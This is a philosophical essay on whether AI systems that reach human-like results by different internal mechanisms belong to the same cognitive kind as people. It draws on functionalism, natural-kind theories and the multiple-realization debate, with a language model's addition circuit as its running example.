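# Whether differences in mechanism make AI cognition a different cognitive kind

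## The question and the ideas it rests on

A cognitive kind is a category of mental states, processes or capacities that are alike enough to support shared explanations and predictions. Memory, reasoning and understanding are the usual candidates. AI systems now do much of what people use these capacities to do, often through different internal mechanisms. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these systems have the same capacities as people or different ones that go by the same names.

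Addition gives a small example. Someone who learned arithmetic at school will probably work out 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1 and adding up the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also answers 95, but it uses a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer (near 92) and one that finds its last digit (5), which then combine. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its output described the school method, including the carrying.

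The tracing technique gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works through a simplified stand-in for the real network. The model is also more like people than the contrast suggests, since it has memorized the sums of single digits, as many of us have. But if the picture is roughly right, the question is whether the woman and the model exercise one capacity or two.

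### Three separate questions

Arguments about machine minds often mix up three questions: whether a system has cognition at all, whether it has less of some human capacity than people have, and whether it has a different kind of capacity. The same test results can seem to answer any of them.

Theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, is one example. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the experiments in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the subject should predict that she will believe it contains chocolate. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, passed the original version but often failed the altered one. Ullman concluded that whatever these models contain is probably not theory of mind. That conclusion is about whether they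 have the capacity at all. Another team wrote new tests and found that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people, which seems to be a difference of degree. Others argued that a system that perceives and processes the world differently should be expected to show theory of mind in a different form, which is at least a step towards saying that the capacity is of another kind.

These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the reasoning holds up better. When Pi and colleagues stated explicitly that people can see inside a transparent bag, many of the errors went away. The errors therefore seem to have come more from missing information about transparent bags than from how the models handled beliefs. This weakens Ullman's conclusion but doesn't help decide between "less" and "different".

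Keller and Eisenmann object to treating cognition as all-or-nothing. If it were, any clear gap between a person and a model on a cognitive task would prove that the model lacked the capacity altogether, and they point out that such capacities vary a good deal even among people. They would therefore ask how much of a capacity a model has rather than whether it has it. This seems right as far as it goes, but a continuum assumes that people and models can be placed on a single scale, and those who think AI cognition is a different kind deny this.

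*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) flatly denies this, calling the distinction between human and artificial participants in a conversation "not one of degree but of kind", on the grounds that a language model takes no part in the shared practices that give human words their meaning. This argument does not depend on mechanism, and would apply equally to a model that added numbers by carrying the 1 exactly as schoolchildren do. Two people can therefore agree that machine cognition is different in kind while making unrelated claims that require different evidence.

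The word "alien" causes similar trouble. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) collects several of its uses. One writer calls advanced AI an alien mind because of the process that produced it. Others use the word for goals and a psychology that might be inscrutable, and still others for scientific ideas that existing research communities would be unlikely to think of. People can understand ideas of that last sort once someone states them. An AI's strange origin or strange ideas don't by themselves show that its reasoning belongs to a different cognitive kind.

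Whether two systems differ in cognitive kind is a separate question from which one performs better. A child who gets half her sums wrong is worse at arithmetic than her teacher, but presumably has the same kind of ability. A pocket calculator outperforms them both, and it remains an open question whether what it does is the same kind of thing as what they do.

### Function and mechanism

The functional role of a state or process is what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Some everyday categories depend only on functional role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* uses mousetraps and keys as examples. A mousetrap can be a spring and a bar, a sheet of glue or a box, as long as it catches mice, and a key can be metal, plastic or digital, as long as it opens locks. But a crystal of cubic zirconia as hard and clear as a diamond would still not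 be a diamond, because diamonds are carbon with a particular lattice structure.

A mechanism is the organized parts and operations that produce a capacity. In the spring trap, the mouse moves the trigger, which frees the spring, which drives the bar down. The glue trap has no moving parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as any set of parts whose organized activities are responsible for some phenomenon, which includes things that serve no purpose, such as the greenhouse effect. It also lists stricter definitions that philosophers developed for different ends. For instance, some require that the parts could in principle exist outside the mechanism, and some require that the mechanism behave regularly. Whether two systems use different mechanisms can therefore depend on the definition, since they may differ under a strict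 definition but match under a looser one.

Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, much as we define a mousetrap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with the stock example of pain. Pain tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On a functionalist theory, any creature with an internal state that fits this description is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. The identity theory, an older rival, holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, which seems to rule out mental states in anything with a brain unlike ours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) applies functionalism to memory in its abstract, which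 says that if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function counts as a memory.

Functionalism does not settle the case of the sum, even though the woman and the model both return 95. Functionalists care about what internal states do, and for most of them matching outputs are not enough. A giant look-up table holding a ready-made reply to every possible question would always answer appropriately, but many philosophers would still deny that it understood anything. A functionalist could likewise hold that the woman and the model differ in function, because she has a state whose job is to carry the 1 and the model has none. A functionalist could also call that difference an irrelevant detail, since the theory does not specify how much detail a functional role includes.

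Consciousness is a separate question. Some philosophers accept functionalism for belief and understanding but reject it for sensations, and we could establish whether a model adds or remembers as people do without learning whether it feels anything.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with numerical weights on the connections between them, that its developers train to predict text. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts into three numbers. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in order. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The vector for "bat" may at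 first contain information about both the animal and the sport, then lose the information about the animal if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for each possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

The weights determine what each layer does. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to improve the network's predictions over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against inferring from this that the finished model only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the network, but it doesn't describe the mechanisms the network developed. For example, nobody programmed the two paths for 36 + 59, so researchers had to discover them. Models memorize some passages word for word,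 but their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they are not look-up tables.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on the preferences of human raters. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this further training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a filter laid over a neutral core, as people often picture it. Two models trained from the same base can behave quite differently.

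The weights don't change while people use the model after training. Beyond the weights, the model can use only the text it is currently given, up to a maximum length known as the context window, which Lin treats as its working memory. A product built around the model can also save material in an outside store and feed it back into the context later, or let the model call on tools such as a search engine. Someone who asks whether "the AI" remembers a conversation may therefore be asking about information in the weights, the context or the outside store, and may mean either the bare model or the whole product.

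Developers have trained many recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can solve problems that take more successive steps than fit into a single pass through its layers. The text is less dependable as a record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models can even do better after training on nonsensical steps. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a related mismatch, though it came after the answer. Comparing mechanisms therefore requires evidence beyond the model's own account of itself.

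### The candidate answers

One answer is that function determines the cognitive kind. The woman and the model both take two numbers and return their sum, so both add, and how each does it has no bearing on what adding is. Cappelen and Dever hold a view about mental states in general that has much the same practical result. As Millière and Buckner describe it, our ordinary judgments that someone answered a question are as reliable for language models as for people, and answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we may ascribe those to models too without first inspecting their circuits.

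The opposite answer is that the mechanism determines the kind. Adding by carrying and adding by estimate-plus-last-digit would then be two capacities that share a name, much as diamond and cubic zirconia are two substances that look alike. This doesn't require the identity theory, because the mechanism that matters could be a procedure rather than a type of tissue. But differences between people are a problem for this answer too. Plenty of adults would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and hardly anyone thinks they have a different capacity from people who carry.

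There could also be a broad cognitive kind with human and machine subkinds. The account in Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) would fit this view. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in models. At the lowest, a model forms an internal feature that links the varied appearances of one thing or property. At the second, it learns factual connections between features and tracks changes in the world. At the top, it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They think this organization can support something like the unification that understanding provides, but that it still differs from human cognition because models use a mixture of dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Chalmers similarly proposes looking in AI systems for "generalized" attitudes, which abstract from the particular features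 of human belief and desire.

Finally, the question may have no answer until someone says what the category is for. Keller and Eisenmann report a framework on which the same machine can understand by an account based on abilities and fail to understand by one that requires adequate internal models. Millière and Buckner suspect that some disputes about whether models reason come from people trying to explain different things. Once a purpose is given, a grouping can serve it well or badly, so the choice of grouping need not be arbitrary. Someone who only wants to know how often the sums are right can group the woman with the model. Someone looking for errors should separate them, because a person who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, whereas a model whose last-digit path failed would presumably be only a few off, at around 92. Whether one such purpose is a better basis for the category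 than the others depends on what makes a category a natural kind, one that is useful in the sciences for induction and explanation.

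## When a category counts as a natural kind

A geologist who has examined hundreds of emeralds and found them all green will expect the next one to be green too. "Emerald" is a projectible category, meaning that we can reliably expect what we find in some of its members to be true of others. Many categories are not projectible. If the first ten things on someone's desk are plastic, we have little reason to expect the eleventh to be plastic too.

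Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that more evidence would not explain the difference. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, say 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second predicts that emeralds first examined in 2101 will be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" is no logical reason to prefer "green", because someone brought up on "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green) would also need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen.

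Quine (1969) held that green things form a kind and grue things don't. He thought people are born with a rough sense of which things are alike, presumably tuned by natural selection, and that science then corrects it, for instance by no longer classing whales as fish. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) concludes that nobody can work out by reflection alone which categories are projectible, because such judgments always depend on what we already know about the world. He contrasts genes with fish forks. Geneticists can't define "gene" as they please, because they need the word for predictions and explanations, but a fish fork can be more or less whatever diners agree it is.

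"Adding" may or may not be a projectible category, meaning one where findings about some members can be extended to others. People tend to be slower at sums that involve carrying, but there is no reason to expect the same of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language model that added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a last digit. A model that answers without writing out any steps does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not the sum involves a carry. One failed inference doesn't rule out a kind, since members of a kind can vary. The main accounts of natural kinds differ on how much variation is too much and on what must explain the similarities.

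### Essences

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea that natural kinds have essences. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical composition. He argued that it wouldn't be water, even if nobody in 1750 could have told the two apart. On this view, a category is a natural kind if all its members, and nothing else, share some underlying property, usually a microstructure, that they could not lack. Such kinds would be projectible. If the structure of water determines its boiling point, for example, we can measure the boiling point of one pure sample and predict that of the next.

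Essentialism fits psychology badly, though it seems to settle quickly that the woman who adds by carrying and Haiku belong to different kinds, since one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, names four conditions that essentialists usually impose and that he thinks conflict with how scientists classify. The defining properties must be necessary and sufficient for membership, intrinsic to the thing, and microstructural, and they must belong to the kind in every possible world.

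In *Memory as a cognitive kind*, Pöyhönen (2015) applies a strict and a relaxed essentialism to human memory. The strict version counts a category as a kind only if it takes part in exceptionless laws or has irreducible inner dispositions, which rules out memory and almost everything else outside physics. The relaxed version requires only a shared internal structure, so elms and beeches might qualify. But brains vary with genes and experience, so no two people have identical memory circuits, and it is unclear how alike the circuits would have to be. Internal structure also can't fully explain memory, because evolution fitted our capacities to particular surroundings.

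The quick verdict is worth little, because a microstructural standard strict enough to separate the woman from Haiku would also separate her from her sister. An essentialist could choose a more abstract standard, such as the procedure of carrying, but that would still exclude people who add by other methods.

### Clusters held together by a mechanism

Boyd keeps the idea that something underlies the similarities but drops the demand for a property that every member has. In what he calls a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties often occur together because of one or more mechanisms. Species are his main example. Tigers share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and interbreeding keeps those features together in the population. A tiger may lack some of these features and still be a tiger. Boyd thinks some cases should have no definite answer, because new species arise through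 intermediate populations and a definition that imposed a sharp boundary on them would misdescribe evolution.

Boyd includes the mechanism to explain projectibility, a problem he finds in Locke. Suppose every sample of some substance so far has had a certain power because of its hidden structure. We can expect the next sample to have that power only if we have reason to think its structure is similar, and an arbitrary category gives us no such reason. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) quote the claim that philosophers of science have come as close to a consensus on Boyd's theory as they do on anything, but object that the theory leaves out classifications that scientists use successfully.

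If a shared mechanism is what makes a category a natural kind, discovering that its members have different mechanisms should split it. The standard example is the patient H.M., whose case Craver (2004) sets out as an argument in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*. Surgeons removed H.M.'s hippocampus on both sides to relieve life-threatening seizures. Afterward he could still learn new skills but could not retain new facts or events, so memory for skills and memory for facts can fail independently. According to the argument, things that can fail independently have different mechanisms, and a natural kind has only one mechanism in each instance, so these are two kinds of memory.

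Craver accepts the conclusion but doubts the general rule. Either kidney can fail without the other, yet nobody infers that there are two kinds of blood filtering. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used the same form of argument to conclude that the self is an illusion. One of his cases was a woman whose brain damage left her unable to recognize shapes but still able to post a letter through a slot. Craver resists this conclusion too, because the self might be a bundle of separable capacities. He thinks we split a capacity only when the parts also differ in their history or in their place in the person's life. The two kinds of memory meet this condition, because people acquire skills by doing things and factual memories by encountering facts and events. Even sea slugs also have a simple form of skill memory.

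His rule concerns two mechanisms inside one individual, but the woman and Haiku are separate individuals with one mechanism each. Splitting a kind across individuals takes a further argument, such as Jaegwon Kim's argument about jade, a single name for two minerals. Still, on a strict reading of Boyd, if one mechanism keeps the properties together in people and another does so in models, people and models belong to different kinds even where the properties match. Cheng and Werning apply a similar standard to episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. They argue that it is a natural kind because it has uniform causal mechanisms, with the hippocampus as the main anatomical substrate. Language models have no hippocampus, but whether that excludes them depends on whether the hippocampus is part of what makes episodic memory the kind it is or just where the mechanism is found in humans.

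On a looser reading, the mechanism can be any causal pattern that keeps the properties together, and it can lie partly outside the individual. One could then argue that the woman and Haiku share a mechanism, because correction keeps both of them close to the right answers. Teachers mark her mistakes, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights that produced the model's. But this would explain only why both are usually right, not why her errors, her speed and her account of her method go together, which is most of what a psychologist would want to know.

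### Nodes in causal networks

Khalidi's account of kinds doesn't require a mechanism. He defines a kind as a property, or a set of properties, with systematic causal links to others. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects in some domain, the kinds would be the points where many arrows meet. He objects to the strict version of Boyd's theory because often nothing that should be called a mechanism holds the properties together, since a function or a relation to other things may do so instead. He also argues that the properties needn't be in equilibrium, because independent causes may keep producing them. Camillo, in *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, adopts Khalidi's account because it is less demanding than its rivals and, he thinks, still supports prediction, new inferences and intervention.

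Khalidi defends cognitive kinds largely by arguing that they don't line up with kinds of brain structure. Researchers long associated the hippocampus with navigation and memory for events, but imaging studies now implicate it in perception, attention and language as well. Smaller structures may not specialize either. Khalidi cites Michael Anderson, who reports that even single neurons in a roundworm can serve both sensing and movement. Khalidi also argues that psychologists often identify a cognitive capacity partly by the thinker's surroundings and past, which neuroscientists mostly leave out when they classify brain structures. If he is right, two thinkers with identical brains could still differ in cognitive kind.

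He also sees no reason to exclude artificial things. Synthetic chemicals, genetically engineered organisms and AI systems are no less real because people made them.

Khalidi distinguishes kinds by their causal connections. The woman and Haiku could share a kind if adding has the same regular causes and effects in both, whatever happens in between. This seems to support grouping people with machines, but his argument about surroundings and history can also count against it. The woman learned from teachers and uses sums to check her change, while Haiku learned from text and takes in only text when it does a sum. Whether these differences matter depends on the capacity, so his account allows a shared kind but doesn't guarantee one.

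Khalidi's account also allows kinds to overlap. He suggests that humans as a whole and people from one cultural background may both be real groupings for psychologists to generalize about, because they capture different causal processes. "Adders" could likewise be a broad kind that contains narrower human and machine kinds. A drawback is that the account makes kinds very easy to find. Pöyhönen worries that even Boyd's theory, which is stricter than Khalidi's, might have to count markets, revolutions and storms as kinds.

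### Kinds fixed by origin

Some categories depend on where their members came from. Many biologists regard a species as a lineage, so an animal on another planet that was exactly like a tiger would not be one. Ruth Millikan and others treat biological functions in a similar way. The function of a heart is to pump blood rather than to thump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. On such accounts, a category is a natural kind if a common history of copying or selection explains why its members are alike, and things with separate histories belong to different kinds, however similar they are. Common origin doesn't ensure common function, though. Khalidi notes that feathers kept animals warm before they served for flight.

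Whether a machine capacity belongs to the same kind as a human one depends on which history counts. If biological descent counts, no machine capacity belongs with ours. Human memory has animal ancestors, while the weights of a neural network typically start as random numbers. If selection for an effect counts, machine capacities are more likely to qualify. Khalidi mentions Justin Garson's proposal that a trait can gain a function when a process retains it for what it does, which covers learning by trial and error. Training seems similar enough, because getting sums right helps a model predict text that contains them. Haiku's two paths might therefore have the function of adding in the same sense as the woman's carrying does.

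Copying is another route, since the books and worksheets she learned from belong to the same arithmetical tradition as the model's training text. This is more plausible for addition than for memory, because people don't learn to remember from worksheets.

Accounts based on origin are weakest at prediction. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical duplicate of him. A duplicate of the woman made this way would have no schooling or ancestors, but it would carry the 1 and make the same mistakes she does. Anyone predicting what it would do next should group it with her.

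### Craver's objection to the mechanism clause

Boyd's theory attracts people because it seems to avoid both essences and the view that kinds are mere conventions. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that the idea of a mechanism still depends partly on convention, because human choices partly determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins.

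A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so what belongs to it depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain how a car warms its passengers, the engine's coolant is part of the mechanism and the steering column isn't. Pöyhönen applies this to memory. Neuroscientists look for its mechanism inside the skull. Researchers on "transactive memory" study couples, who often recall an event by taking turns offering fragments until one of them retrieves the missing detail. Their mechanism includes two brains and a conversation. A third approach includes written records. Each approach finds a stable cluster of properties with real causes behind it, so memory has at least three candidate mechanisms.

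It's no easier to say where each of them stops. People and their surroundings affect each other, and no obvious break in the causes marks the edge of the system. The same problem arises when Haiku's successors write out their working before they answer. The written steps affect everything that follows, so they may be part of the mechanism, but if so, the woman's pencil and paper may be part of hers.

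Boyd's theory uses a type of mechanism to define a kind, but a type of mechanism is itself a kind, so it needs a definition too. The theory becomes circular if we say that two mechanisms are of the same type because they both produce memory, since memory is the category they were meant to justify. Whether two mechanisms match also depends on how finely we describe them. The woman and Haiku both work out the last digit and combine it with information about the rest of the number, but a more detailed description separates them, because she carries and Haiku estimates. Both descriptions are true, and we can't tell from the systems themselves which one to use.

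Pöyhönen thinks the trouble is less serious where nature has parts with few connections between them, as in metals and chemical compounds. Minds often aren't like that, because evolution reuses old parts and relies on stable features of the environment. There is little reason to expect the parts of a trained network to be less connected, since nobody designed its circuits to be separable.

Pöyhönen defends a version of the obvious reply to Craver, which is that some choices of mechanism still support better predictions than others. He argues that knowing something is a case of memory tells us little about new situations unless we also know how the causes produce the properties. Someone who understands the neural basis of spatial memory can predict how damage to the hippocampus will affect navigation. Similarly, someone who knows how couples prompt each other can predict when they will remember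 more than two people working alone.

The sum supports him, because knowing the two mechanisms helps us predict how the woman and Haiku would handle thirty-digit numbers. The woman carries, which repeats the same few steps for each column, so she should manage with paper and patience. Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit, which fixes the answer to 36 + 59 because only one number ending in 5 lies within five of 92. With thirty digits, a rough estimate and a last digit would leave almost all the digits in the middle undetermined. We would therefore expect Haiku to need another method for long sums, which we could not have inferred from a perfect record on two-digit sums.

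But the mechanism was the better guide there because of the question we asked. We can rank categories by predictive success once we have settled on a question, and each of the three memory categories does well on its own question. To go beyond a single question, we can prefer categories that help with many unrelated ones, much as John Stuart Mill wanted the members of a class to share as many properties as possible. This narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. Khalidi thinks no more is needed, since our interests select which causal structures we study but don't create them. Pöyhönen is less satisfied, because he thinks that unless something also limits which aims are acceptable, we will be drawing the boundaries of kinds ourselves, as Locke thought. He therefore keeps Boyd's theory as an account of why inferences succeed, but not as an inventory of what exists.

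This concession seems right. Craver has undermined the hope that mechanisms alone could settle a dispute about categories, but he has not shown that all categories are equally good, since "grue" is useless for any predictive purpose anyone has thought of. Boyd himself later wrote that kinds are natural only relative to the inferences of a particular discipline, and *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* recommends studying every kind together with scientists' aims in referring to it. A diagram of a machine's circuits won't settle whether the machine "really" adds until the people arguing about it agree on what they want the category for.

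### What they would need to know about an AI system

Before examining an AI system, an essentialist would have to identify an inner property that all human adders share, and psychologists have not found one. Until they do, no discovery about a model's circuits could show that the model has or lacks the essence of adding.

A follower of Boyd would need to know which properties go together in people, whether the same ones go together in the model, and what keeps them together. Researchers could learn some of this by disabling the path that finds the last digit and seeing which other abilities fail with it. The tracing of Haiku's addition is a start, but it covers only small sums in one model that is now old. A follower of Boyd would also have to say what the category is meant to explain, since Craver's objection applies directly to this view.

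Applying Khalidi's account requires less circuit tracing and more study of causes and effects. A researcher would want to know what triggers the capacity, what else it changes, and whether these links hold when the task or setting changes. The researcher would also have to specify whether they meant the model alone or the whole product, since the two can have quite different effects.

Those who classify capacities by origin need to know what a model's training data contained and which effects of a circuit led the training algorithm to strengthen it. Developers often release a model's weights without its training data. Outsiders could then trace every step of how the model adds two numbers and still be unable to classify that capacity by its origin.

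## One function carried out by different mechanisms

Philosophers debated whether different mechanisms can belong to one mental kind long before language models existed. Their usual example was pain in animals. In multiple realization, relevantly different mechanisms carry out the same function, and each one "realizes" it. Philosophers who think pain has many realizations usually conclude that its function determines what kind it is. Some of their opponents accept the same facts but conclude that "pain" covers several kinds.

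### Pain and money

Putnam started the debate in 1967 by asking what the identity theory of mind and brain would require. In a passage that Kim (1992) quotes in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Putnam argued that an identity theorist would have to name one physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and can't occur in any creature incapable of pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state. Putnam thought the theory would fail if even one psychological term applied to both a mammal and an octopus but had a different physical correlate in each. *Does neuroplasticity support the hypothesis of multiple realizability?* reports that he found such a case overwhelmingly probable.

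The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises. The first is that some mental kinds are realized by several distinct physical kinds, and the second is that a kind with several such realizers can't be identical to any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so critics have either challenged the first premise, which Putnam presented as likely rather than established, or accepted it and drawn a further conclusion that he would not have wanted.

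In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) applied the idea to sciences other than physics. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People have paid for things with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering them all would be an enormous list joined by "or", and physicists would have no law about it. If economists treated each physical form of money as a separate kind, they could not state any law about money in general.

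Fodor also explained how one law can cover physically different states. Suppose it is a psychological law that pain makes animals avoid whatever caused it. In a person, the neural state involved in pain leads to another by the laws of physiology, and in an octopus a quite different state leads to a different result. The psychological law holds for both animals if each form of pain leads to some form of avoidance, but it has an exception if one form doesn't, even though no physical law has an exception. Fodor counted this in favour of his account, because psychological laws do have exceptions.

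He expected machines to strengthen his case, because if an automaton without neurons could fit the same psychological descriptions as an animal, no neurological kind could match the psychological kind they shared.

### Kim's argument from jade

"Jade" is one name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Kim asks us to imagine that people have recorded millions of green samples of jade, and that every one of them turns out to have been jadeite. The records would strongly support "jadeite is green" but would tell us nothing about nephrite. So "jade is green" is not projectible, even though every recorded sample fits it. Kim thinks a mental category with unlike realizers is in the same position:

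1. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, which is why findings about some members carry over to others.
2. Each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it.
3. In different creatures, physical states with different causal powers realize the same mental state.
4. So instances of that mental state in different creatures have different causal powers, and findings about one creature don't carry over to another.
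5. So that mental state is not a scientific kind.

The third premise is Putnam's own, so his followers can't easily reject it. To reject the second, they would have to say that mental states have powers nothing physical accounts for, and few of them would want to. Kim's example is the claim that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is true of people, that is because of how human brains are wired, and we would have no reason to expect it of Martians with different wiring.

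Kim answers the objection that any category can be split this way, for instance by calling emeralds "African or non-African emeralds". He says this "or" is harmless because the two groups are alike in the relevant respects. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) gives a medical example of a harmful "or". Suppose 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took ibuprofen and it helped them all. They all also have "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the same records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the patients had lupus.

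Kim would keep psychology but divide it into local theories, one of human pain, one of reptile pain and so on, each explained by the physiology of the creatures it covers. The word "pain" could keep its shared criteria, as "jade" does, without picking out a kind. Kim answers the objection that people's brains also differ too much for a single theory by saying that neuroscientists have good reason to expect broad similarity within a species. But he admits that a unified human psychology depends on this fortunate fact, since each person would need a separate theory if people varied enough.

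### Do unlike things behave alike?

Fodor's 1974 paper already contained a reply. He wrote that any two things share indefinitely many properties, however different their physical structure, and that some of those shared properties might support laws. If so, step 4 doesn't follow, because two states can differ in many of their powers and still share the ones that a psychologist cares about.

Putnam gives the example, which Block repeats, of a rigid round peg one inch across that won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. The explanation is geometrical, and it holds whether the peg is metal, wood or glass. Someone who had only ever tried metal pegs could confidently predict that a wooden one wouldn't fit, although metal and wood differ in structure at least as much as the two kinds of jade do. But they couldn't predict how the wooden peg would burn. A category may therefore be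 projectible for one property and not for another, so Kim's conclusion that pain is not a kind seems too sweeping. He is entitled to say that findings which depend on the wiring will not carry over.

Block uses a computer to make a similar point about explanations. A mistake in a program explains why every machine running it gives the same wrong answer, whatever the hardware. But we need to look at the hardware to explain errors caused by vibration. He concludes that much, though not all, of the case for independent sciences at different levels survives Kim's attack. He also notes that Kim needs an unusual, objective notion of projectibility. Normally the word concerns what we are justified in expecting, which depends on what we know. In Kim's sense, the evidence either supports the next case or doesn't, whether or not anyone knows it. Block grants Kim this notion, under which we can be wrong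 about whether a category is projectible.

None of this explains why different mechanisms should ever fall under the same laws. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) recounts that Fodor himself asked the title question when defending his view against Kim. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (Rosenberg 2001) offers part of an answer for living things. Natural selection keeps variants because of their effects, so different structures with the same effects will survive side by side. Neural network training is similar in this respect.

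But Rosenberg doesn't think this is enough to support laws about functional kinds. If selection acts on effects regardless of structure, it does nothing to keep the mechanisms alike in other ways, so exceptions to the laws build up. Biologists could say that all genes are made of DNA until they found viruses whose genes are made of RNA. He counts prions, misshapen proteins that pass on their shape, as another exception. On this account, we should expect different mechanisms to share the effects that selection favoured, but we would need a separate reason to expect them to share anything else.

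### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro questioned whether anything, including pain, could have many realizations. Weiskopf (2020) sets out Shapiro's argument in *The functional unity of special science kinds* using two corkscrews. A winged corkscrew lifts the cork with a pair of arms, and a waiter's corkscrew uses a single lever against the rim of the bottle.

1. Two things that perform the same function either differ in the properties that enable them to perform it or they don't.
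2. If they do differ in those properties, they belong to different kinds, because causal powers determine kinds. There is then no single kind that both of them realize.
3. If they don't differ in those properties, they perform the function in the same way, so there is only one realization.
4. So a single kind never has more than one realization.

The winged corkscrew and the waiter's corkscrew fall under the second premise. Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of different colours fall under the third, because colour doesn't affect how they pull a cork. By the same argument, the difference between an adder that runs on neurons and one that runs on chips is relevant only if the material changes how the adding happens.

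Shapiro applied the argument to eyes. An insect's compound eye and our camera-like eye form images by different means, so on his view we can say little about eyes in general except that they are for seeing, which is true by definition. He still thought the category was useful to biologists, because comparing different eyes helps them find which parts of each matter for sight. Rosenberg objects that this is not enough for people who defend psychology as an independent science. They want its categories to explain things, and on Shapiro's account the category "eye" would only group things that need explaining.

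### What horseshoe crabs and mammals both see

Weiskopf replies that eyes which evolved separately have more in common than Shapiro allows. For example, where a smooth change from dark to light begins or ends, people see an illusory thin stripe, called a Mach band, that looks darker or brighter than its surroundings. Other primates, cats and horseshoe crabs are also subject to Mach bands, even though horseshoe crabs have compound eyes, which are built quite differently.

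The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which each strongly lit receptor damps its neighbours' signals. A receptor at the bright end of a gradient has some dimmer neighbours, so it receives slightly less damping than receptors further into the bright area, and its signal is slightly stronger than theirs. The reverse happens at the dark end. Lateral inhibition also sharpens edges, which is presumably why it evolved, and the bands are a side effect.

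In the crab, branches from one cell in each unit of the eye spread to neighbouring units in a seemingly random tangle, and the chemical messenger is histamine. The mammalian retina has neat layers and far more types of cell. Its damping seems to start in horizontal cells, which link neighbouring receptors in highly specific patterns, are electrically coupled into something like a single sheet, and use a different messenger, GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that produce the damping with circuits and no chemical messengers. A drug that blocked histamine and GABA would disrupt the biological eyes but not the silicon retinas.

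If this explanation is right, the second premise of Shapiro's argument is false. Crab and mammal eyes rely on different mechanisms for vision, yet both produce a specific illusion that nobody could have deduced from the definition of an eye. Weiskopf acknowledges that inhibition may not reach far enough across the retina to explain related contrast effects, and that simple versions of the theory don't explain why the bands are missing at sharp edges. But he points out that even if something else causes the bands, different circuits still carry out lateral inhibition.

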